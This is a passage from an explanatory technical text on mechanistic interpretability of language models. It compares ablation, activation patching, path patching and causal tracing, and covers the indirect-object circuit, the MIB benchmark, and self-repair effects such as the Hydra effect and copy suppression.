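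Optimal ablation measures only what a component contributes by varying across the chosen inputs. If a component's output is the same on every input in the test set, the optimal constant is that output, and the loss is zero even if the model would fail without the component. Mean and resample ablation have the same limit, but zero ablation does not.

### Early studies of head removal

In 2019 two groups removed heads from trained transformers to find out how many the models needed. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig used zero ablation on an English-to-French translation model and on BERT, a Google language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder read the English sentence, and its decoder wrote the French one. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with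 a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the intact model scored 36.05.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" removed a translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and 4 of those raised it. No removal lowered it by more than 0.53 points. The paper then reduced individual layers to their single best head, which barely affected the score for most layers. But in the last layer where the decoder reads from the encoder, keeping only one head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

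Performance held up less well when Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model at once. They ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one affected the model's loss, then removed them in order, starting with those that affected the loss least. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached an adjustable gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model. They then resumed training with a penalty for every open gate, which gradually shut off the heads that were easiest to do without. With 10 heads left, the score was within 0.15 BLEU of the full model's. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

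The heads removed last tended to have recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A model reduced to 17 encoder heads still had heads for all of these functions.

### Why a small loss does not make a head idle

Michel and colleagues say only that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model", and their own results rule out the stronger claim that most heads do nothing. When they kept just 20% of the encoder's heads, removing about 77, the translation score fell by some 6 points to around 30, although removing most of those heads one at a time had seemed harmless. If the removed heads had all been idle, removing them together would have been harmless too. Many must have been doing work that the remaining heads could cover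 when only one was missing.

The study by Voita and colleagues is even weaker evidence about the original heads, because they kept training the encoder while removing heads. They saw functions "drift" as heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over the encoder's work, but other parts of the encoder still could. Their result shows how few heads a model can learn to work with.

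Models trained from scratch with the same few heads generally did worse than the pruned ones, by about half a BLEU point in the smallest configurations on news text. Having many heads during training seems to help even if the finished model can lose most of them. Michel and colleagues likewise found that all heads mattered about equally in the first two epochs (passes through the training data), and that a large group of expendable heads appeared only by about the tenth.

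*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a later theoretical paper, offers one possible explanation for the surplus heads. In its model, each input has one relevant token and the data contain a fixed number of hidden features. After training, roughly one head per feature is needed and the others can be removed. The number of removable heads would then depend on the data as much as on the model. However, the number of features in real text is unknown, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on the other heads.

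Averaging can also hide a head's effect. If a head helps on half the sentences and hurts equally on the rest, removing it leaves the average unchanged. Michel and colleagues ran into this problem when ranking heads, so they used the absolute size of the effect on each example to keep positive and negative effects from canceling.

A head that appears unimportant may do a job that is rarely needed. If BERT needs a certain head for one sentence pair in 500, removing it lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reduced one BERT layer at a time to a single head, and drops as large as 0.96 points were not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a head like this. The paper notes that its test sets were small and repeats the single-head removals on a different kind of text. The effects in the two sets correlated at above 0.5,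 which suggests that the most important heads matter generally but doesn't settle what the apparently unimportant ones do.

### A group of neurons that passes the usual checks

A large loss can mislead too, even when removing random components has no effect. Yavuz gives an example in the first of two studies in a small single-author preprint, and describes the preprint's estimates as pilot-scale. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit difference between the two letters and called it the margin.

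To choose candidate neurons, Yavuz zeroed each neuron in two MLP layers separately, took the six with the largest effects, and added six more from those layers that a gradient-based estimate ranked highly. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Zeroing the 12 neurons together cut the margin by 27% (95% confidence interval: 26% to 30%). Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect.

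With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. Adding up the effects of the individual neurons predicted the effect of a subset almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair's joint effect differed noticeably from the sum of its separate effects. Many different subsets produced half of the full effect, and for eight of the ten questions, two such subsets had no neuron in common. No subset cut the margin by half, so the right letter stayed ahead in every test.

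The effects also carried over to new prompts. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the subsets kept nearly the same order of importance, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. On ten new capital questions, zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24%. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, even when the two options changed places.

When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing the activations with their average over other capital questions also had no effect. This suggests that the 12 neurons don't hold the model's knowledge of capitals, although a researcher might well conclude from the earlier results that they do.

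The activations were almost the same on every question. A typical neuron's activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from its average on the other questions by 0.12, or about 5%. Swapping in the value from a question about Stockholm therefore changed very little, while zeroing the neuron changed its activation by about 20 times the usual variation between questions.

This also explains why the group did so well on the other checks. If a neuron adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every question, zeroing it removes nearly the same vector every time, so we should expect similar effects on rephrased and new questions. Successful transfer showed that the model depends on the signal in general, but was not evidence that the signal carries the answer.

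The neurons still did something, but they can't simply have favoured one letter, because that would have raised the margin on some questions and lowered it on others. I can only guess at their role. A constant signal could strengthen the effect of information from other components, or indicate to later layers that the prompt calls for a choice between two options.

The null result from swapping is limited because all the replacement values came from other questions about capitals, so the test could only detect information that differs between such questions. It would have missed neurons that represented "this is a question about a capital". The experiment also covered only one small model, 20 questions and the last token of each prompt, with a single random draw of control neurons per question. In the preprint's second study, on two-step questions, swapping in values from other questions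 did lower the margin substantially, so this control does not always give a null result.

Random neurons are a weak control here because the strongest of thousands of tested neurons will almost always have a larger effect than a random dozen on the prompts used for selection. Testing the group on new questions, as Yavuz did, guards against selecting neurons by luck. Comparing the group with many random draws instead of one would show how unusual the effect is. Replacing the activations with ones from comparable inputs revealed that they were constant, which neither of the other checks would have shown.

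### States that never occur in training

Zeroing those 12 neurons put the model in a state far from any that the capital questions normally produce. This objection applies to ablation in general. Training shaped the later layers to handle the activations that earlier layers actually produce, so their response to other activations may reveal little about how the model normally works.

Mean ablation reduces the problem when a component's output varies little. It keeps the constant part of the signal, which is why it didn't hurt performance on the capital questions. But the average of a component's usual values may never occur in practice, like the 5 in the earlier example, and averaging many vectors can produce one that no input would.

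A resampled output is one the component really produces, but it may not fit with the rest of the model's activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, and one input puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each value is natural on its own. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes, in which every combination of natural values is also natural.

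How badly the values clash depends on the inputs. Li and Janson found relatively high losses from resampling on the indirect-object task, where sentence templates differ, so a replacement may come from a sentence with a different word at nearly every position. Losses were relatively low on a task about dates, where all prompts, such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", share one template.

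They also doubt that staying within the natural distribution is the right standard. One neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination that would never occur naturally. Much of this is harmless, because later layers may process the new combination just as they would the old one. A natural state can also distort the measurement. If resampling makes the model process a sentence about Mary as though it were about Anna, its internal state is normal, but the false information still adds to the measured loss.

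Training a model with dropout, which would often set random components to zero, could prevent this problem. The model's later layers would learn to treat zero as a sign that a component has no information to contribute. But Li and Janson point out that dropout would also encourage the model to spread each task over many components so that it could still perform the task when some were removed. The measurements would be more accurate, but they would apply to a different model whose functions were harder to locate.

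For an existing model, researchers need to know which unnatural states matter. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector v to h has no effect when Wv = 0. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant, because the model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

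Measuring how far an intervention moves an activation does not show whether it worked through a pathway the model normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added artificial pathways to four language models and set them to stay inactive on every test prompt. They then overwrote internal states to change the models' answers, and switched the pathways off to see which changes depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that worked through an artificial pathway, because these tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others.

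Liu and Chen had more success testing the later layers by forcing each neuron back into its natural range and measuring how much of the answer remained. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, a limitation that resampling shares.

Such cases may be rare in models that haven't been altered. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The figure reached about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, but there Liu and Chen had barred the intervention from the directions that normally carry the answer. Their interventions changed answers rather than removing components, so these rates may not apply to ablation.

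A control can narrow down the explanations for an intervention's effect without settling which activation states are natural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at one token position in Gemma 3 changed the model's stated confidence. The same interventions at the next position moved the activations about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect on stated confidence. General disruption would probably do similar harm at both positions, so it explains the result poorly. A dormant pathway that responds only at the first of these positions could still explain it.

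## Replacing a component's activity instead of removing it

An attention head's output may reflect many facts about a sentence, such as that it is in English, that the next word should be a name, and that "John" has occurred twice. Ablating the head removes all of this information. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the head's output with its output on a second sentence that differs from the original in one chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from an Italian version of the prompt tests which components track the language, while copying them from "The Louvre is in" tests which components track the landmark.

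### Three runs of the model

On the indirect-object task, a researcher runs the model on the clean sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and saves its activations. She then runs it on a corrupted sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". Finally, she runs the corrupted sentence again, but replaces one head's output with the value saved from the clean run. If the model now gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the head's output contains information that distinguishes the two sentences and affects the answer.

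Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, score the result as the share of the logit difference (LD) that the patch restores:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is calculated with "Mary" as the right answer in all three runs. If it is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and −1.5 after the patch, the effect is 1.5/6.0, or 0.25.

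The corrupted sentence determines what the experiment can find. The table adapts several options from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Corrupted sentence | What differs from the clean one | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | The correct name and its position | Components that track either |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | The correct name, but not its position | Components that track the name itself |
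| When Mary and John …, Alice gave | No name occurs twice | Components that detect the repetition |
| When Alice and Bob …, Carol gave | All the names, and no name occurs twice | Most components involved in the task |

Like mean and resample ablation, patching cannot detect a component that responds identically to both sentences, however important that component is.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

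Researchers can also copy a component's activity from the corrupted run into the clean one. This method, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior. Copying from clean to corrupted, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient.

The two directions can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit whose output depends on two components, A and B. In the table, 1 means a component has its clean value and 0 means it has its corrupted value.

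| Run | A | B | Answer if the circuit needs A AND B | Answer if it needs A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | Right | Right |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| Clean, with B corrupted | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted, with B restored | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

If the circuit needs both components, corrupting either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring either one repairs the answer completely. A researcher who only corrupted components, or only restored them, could therefore conclude that neither one matters.

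Corrupting A in the clean run and restoring B in the corrupted run produce exactly the same state, and only the baseline differs. In the AND circuit, comparing that state with the clean run implicates A, but comparing it with the corrupted run shows no effect of B.

Restoring a late component can also make it seem responsible for work that earlier components did. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone repairs the answer, because everything important passes through it and its saved activation already reflects the head's work in the clean run. Restoring the head alone doesn't, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising would identify the head, the neuron and both word vectors.

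### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head normally lets every later component respond, so it doesn't reveal which of them use the head's output. To find the individual connections, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver). They paired each sentence with one from the same template that contained three unrelated names, and proceeded as follows:

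1. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its value from the other sentence and holding every other head at its original value. The MLP layers respond freely. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

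Because the other heads are fixed in step 2, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. The final logit difference then measures how much the answer depends on this connection.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. When the receiver was the final scores, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

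Attention patterns showed only which positions the heads read from, so Wang and colleagues separately tested what information the heads moved. They took the residual stream at a name's position and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. For all three heads, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

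They next made the name movers' queries the receiver, because queries help determine where a head attends. They found four heads that read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first. They then repeated the procedure on these heads' values, and again earlier in the model, to find the rest of the circuit.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
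| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Provide a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
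| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads might identify "John" by name or by position. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with values from altered sentences. The original logit difference was 3.55. When the replacement sentences had unrelated names in the same positions, it fell only to 2.45. When they kept the subject's name but reversed the order of the first two names, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Reversing both the name and position signals gave −3.16. The position of the first "John" therefore matters more than the name, a difference that removing the heads could not have revealed.

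### Testing the whole circuit

A proposed circuit should account for the model's behaviour without the other heads. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's. They applied three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.
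- **Completeness:** for any set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave them performing equally well.
- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Each head passed with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

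We need to test for completeness because a circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the mechanism, such as one of the two identical circuits in the imaginary model. If we remove the proposed circuit from the full model, the other circuit still works, which shows that the proposed circuit was incomplete.

The indirect-object circuit appeared complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the discrepancy between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore omit something that the model can use.

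They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the larger circuit, but did worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that when a circuit omits some helpful heads and also the harmful ones, the effects of the two omissions can cancel out, so high faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

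Another gap is the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact in all of these tests. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers together made the model unable to do the task.

The circuit suggests that the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, so repeating the right name should make it fail more often. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final one raised how often the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. These results support the claim that the model relies on repetition, but not every detail of the circuit. In the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

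Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the backward search. Its algorithm starts at the output, keeps the incoming connections whose corruption changes the result, and repeats the process on the components they come from. The researcher still has to choose the corrupted sentences and the measure of success, and these choices can considerably change the circuit the algorithm finds.

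### Causal tracing and the choice of corruption

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, an influential early use of patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model recalls facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"). They then restored the clean activations one place at a time to see which raised the probability of "Paris". Among the MLP layers, restoring the early-middle ones at the subject's last token had the largest effect. They proposed that these layers retrieve the fact, though whether they are also the best place to edit it is a separate question.

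Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. When they replaced the subject with another one ("The Colosseum") instead of adding noise to it, the clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Across their settings, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as substitution did.

The peak also depended on restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. With noise as the corruption, restoring groups of 3, 5 or 10 layers gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects, as we would expect if the layers work together like the parts of the AND circuit. The result is therefore evidence about the group of layers, not about any single layer in it.

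Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. On the indirect-object task, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean sentences. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but after noise the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered all of the logit difference after a swap but only half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks substitution gave a sharper peak than noise did.

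Patching can reveal different components depending on which word is changed, even when the method of corruption is the same. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of patching detected all three. These results can both be correct, since the two corruptions change different information.

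The choice of metric can also hide components. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" left the original answer with an average probability of only 0.03. A patch could lower this by at most 0.03, so harmful heads were hard to detect, and negative name mover 11.10 fell below the detection threshold. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, made the head detectable.

However, a patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 3.0 in the clean run and −3.0 in the corrupted one. A patch that broke the model and left it with no preference between the two answers would give a logit difference of 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately.

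### Predicting the answer after a swap

In the experiments so far, a successful patch moves the answer towards the other sentence's answer. An interchange intervention is more specific and tests whether the network follows a proposed algorithm with intermediate steps. The researcher swaps an intermediate value in the algorithm, works out what the answer should become, and checks whether the corresponding swap in the network gives the same answer.

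*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 as schoolchildren do. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we replace the carried 1 in the first sum with this 0, the algorithm gives 32. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, but replaces the activity thought to represent the carry with the corresponding activity from its run on 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, that supports the hypothesis.

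Ablating the same activity could only have shown that the network needs it to get 42. Many kinds of damage could cause a wrong answer, but very few would cause the answer 32. Copying too much would also give a different answer, since copying everything from the second sum should produce 77. The experiment therefore tests both whether the activity matters and what it represents.

If these predictions hold across many pairs of inputs, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. The choice of pairs also matters, because if both sums involve a carry, or neither does, the algorithm predicts no change, and swapping an irrelevant component would pass the test.

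The carry may not correspond to any single neuron or head. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which looks for it in combinations of activations. The method learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the predicted answers as often as possible. Researchers can use it to find a value spread across many neurons, but they are then selecting a direction because it succeeds on the test.

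### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a direction chosen in this way can change the answer even though the model does not normally use it. Patching along a direction v, a vector of length 1, replaces the activation b with

b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a is the activation on the other input. This gives b the same projection on v as a, and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

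Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the inputs, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second adds its value directly to the logit difference, but it is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every normal input. Let a = (4, 0) and b = (−4, 0).

| Direction patched | New activation | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−4, 0) | 0 |
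| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 4) | +4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −4) | −4 |
| The whole activation | (4, 0) | 0 |

Patching either coordinate alone has no effect. But patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first coordinate to push the second away from zero, which changes the answer. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal direction represents the concept, when the patch has activated the dormant second coordinate.

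This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's 3,072 neurons feed into a vector of only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. On the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They don't reject the method altogether, because they also found a direction in the residual stream that encoded the same information and passed further tests of its role.

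Another interpretation of the table is that the two diagonal directions, with effects of +4 and −4, both represent the concept and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The test can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. These are good reasons to doubt that the definition separates genuine explanations from false ones, but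 the arithmetic above still holds.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of the learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation, which avoids the disputed definition. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as +4 and −4 add up to 0 in the table. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the answer the other way.

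Patching a learned direction often moves a model's answer further than changing the whole input does. In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the sentiment of a film review and measured how far this moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer. Patching a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far. The training procedure had kept rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, and this result held across 14 models.

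This supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion of the training procedure. It also means that a large effect from a learned direction is not, by itself, good evidence that the model uses that direction. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state such assumptions, including the assumption that patching has not activated a dormant pathway.

### How the methods compare on MIB

*MIB*, by Mueller and colleagues, is a benchmark for comparing methods on the same models and tasks. In the half that concerns circuits, each method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It measures how far each circuit's behaviour is from the full model's and combines the results into one score, where 0 is best. For one model with a known, planted circuit, the score is instead the probability that a method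 ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

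Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, and integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging over several steps between the two inputs. The version with integrated gradients performed best overall. These estimates often beat patching each connection separately, which is surprising because they only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the slower method of patching separately. They also note that testing connections one at a time can mispredict what happens when many are missing together, as we would expect from the AND and OR circuits.

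The benchmark tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activity from a contrasting input. As Mueller and colleagues expected, methods that used the same kind of replacement to find their circuits did better than those that used averages or Li and Janson's optimal constants. Because the benchmark's design favours the first group, the scores don't show which replacement value is best in general.

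The other half of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to test whether methods can locate a particular intermediate value. In multiple-choice questions, one such value is the position of the correct option. Distributed alignment search gave the predicted answer in 79% of cases on Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers. Selecting individual neurons gave 56%, and copying the whole activation gave 43%. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation using a few directions from a large set, gave 48% and were generally no better than selecting neurons.

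Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it trains its directions on the kind of score that the benchmark uses. It beats copying the whole activation on CausalGym, an earlier benchmark, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute that lead to the excess effect described above. Their explanation doesn't apply directly to *MIB*'s position test, where the swap has to change which position the model chooses while keeping the original list of options. Copying the whole activation can fail that test by transferring too much.

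The methods did much worse on the carry in addition. On Gemma-2, they scored between 30% and 33% on average, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level, and on Llama-3.1 they showed only faint signs of success. The methods may have missed the carry, since the researchers looked for it at only two token positions, or these models may not add by carrying.

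## When other components compensate for the one removed

In the indirect-object circuit, three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Wang and colleagues removed all three to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which surprised them because the removal should have ruined the answer.

They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output in the ablated model and found new ones. They added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, and two attend to both names equally and copy both. Another favours the first "John", and the last seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The backups were therefore already active before the ablation, though several were doing something different.

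Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout during training, which rewards a model for coping without some of its parts.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it might still contribute to it in GPT-2.

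They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on 15 other prompts in turn. Before and after each replacement, they measured how much every layer added directly to the score of the model's preferred next word.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer hurt the model's output less than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have, even though removal could also disrupt later layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

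In the intact model, the late MLP layers often lower the score of the leading word, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the ablation removed an attention layer that had been raising that score, the MLP layers lowered it less.

Both responses can completely hide the effect of an ablation. Let x be the contribution of the ablated layer, u the normal value of x, and f the response of later layers, so the output is y = x + f.

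- **Erasure:** f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not the layer works.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 while x = u, and f = u when x is missing, so y is always u.

When middle layers of the Chinchilla model were ablated, later attention and MLP layers together restored only about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the score by about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed layer accounted for 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less.

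It is unclear why training would prepare a model for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would reward a model for tolerating such failures.

### Copy suppression

The indirect-object circuit also contains two heads that lower the score of the right answer, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that on ordinary web text, head 10.7 mostly suppresses repeated words. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

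The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token would make it one of the ten whose scores the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, compared with removing its direct effect entirely. They measured this on general text, so it is much stronger evidence about the head's usual role than a result on one kind of sentence.

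Copy suppression produces self-repair as a side effect. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers its score. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker and head 10.7 suppresses it less, which offsets part of the removal's effect. McDougall and colleagues compared the contribution of every later head before and after removing the name movers, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

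The backup heads also contributed, but in the opposite way.

| | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend more to "Mary" and lower its score | Attend less to it, so they lower its score less |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" | Attend more to it, so they raise its score |

The two kinds of head also respond to different information. McDougall and colleagues edited what later heads read from the name movers, removing only the part that directly raises the score of "Mary". This barely changed what most backup heads did, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output.

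Compensation can also hide a component's negative effect on a prediction. Head 10.7 normally suppresses the prediction of a copied word before head 11.10 reads the residual stream. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, head 11.10 reads a stronger prediction and suppresses it more. The ablation therefore makes head 10.7's suppression look weaker than it is.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair is common outside such narrow tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several families of model, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They defined

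self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Each head matters directly for few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

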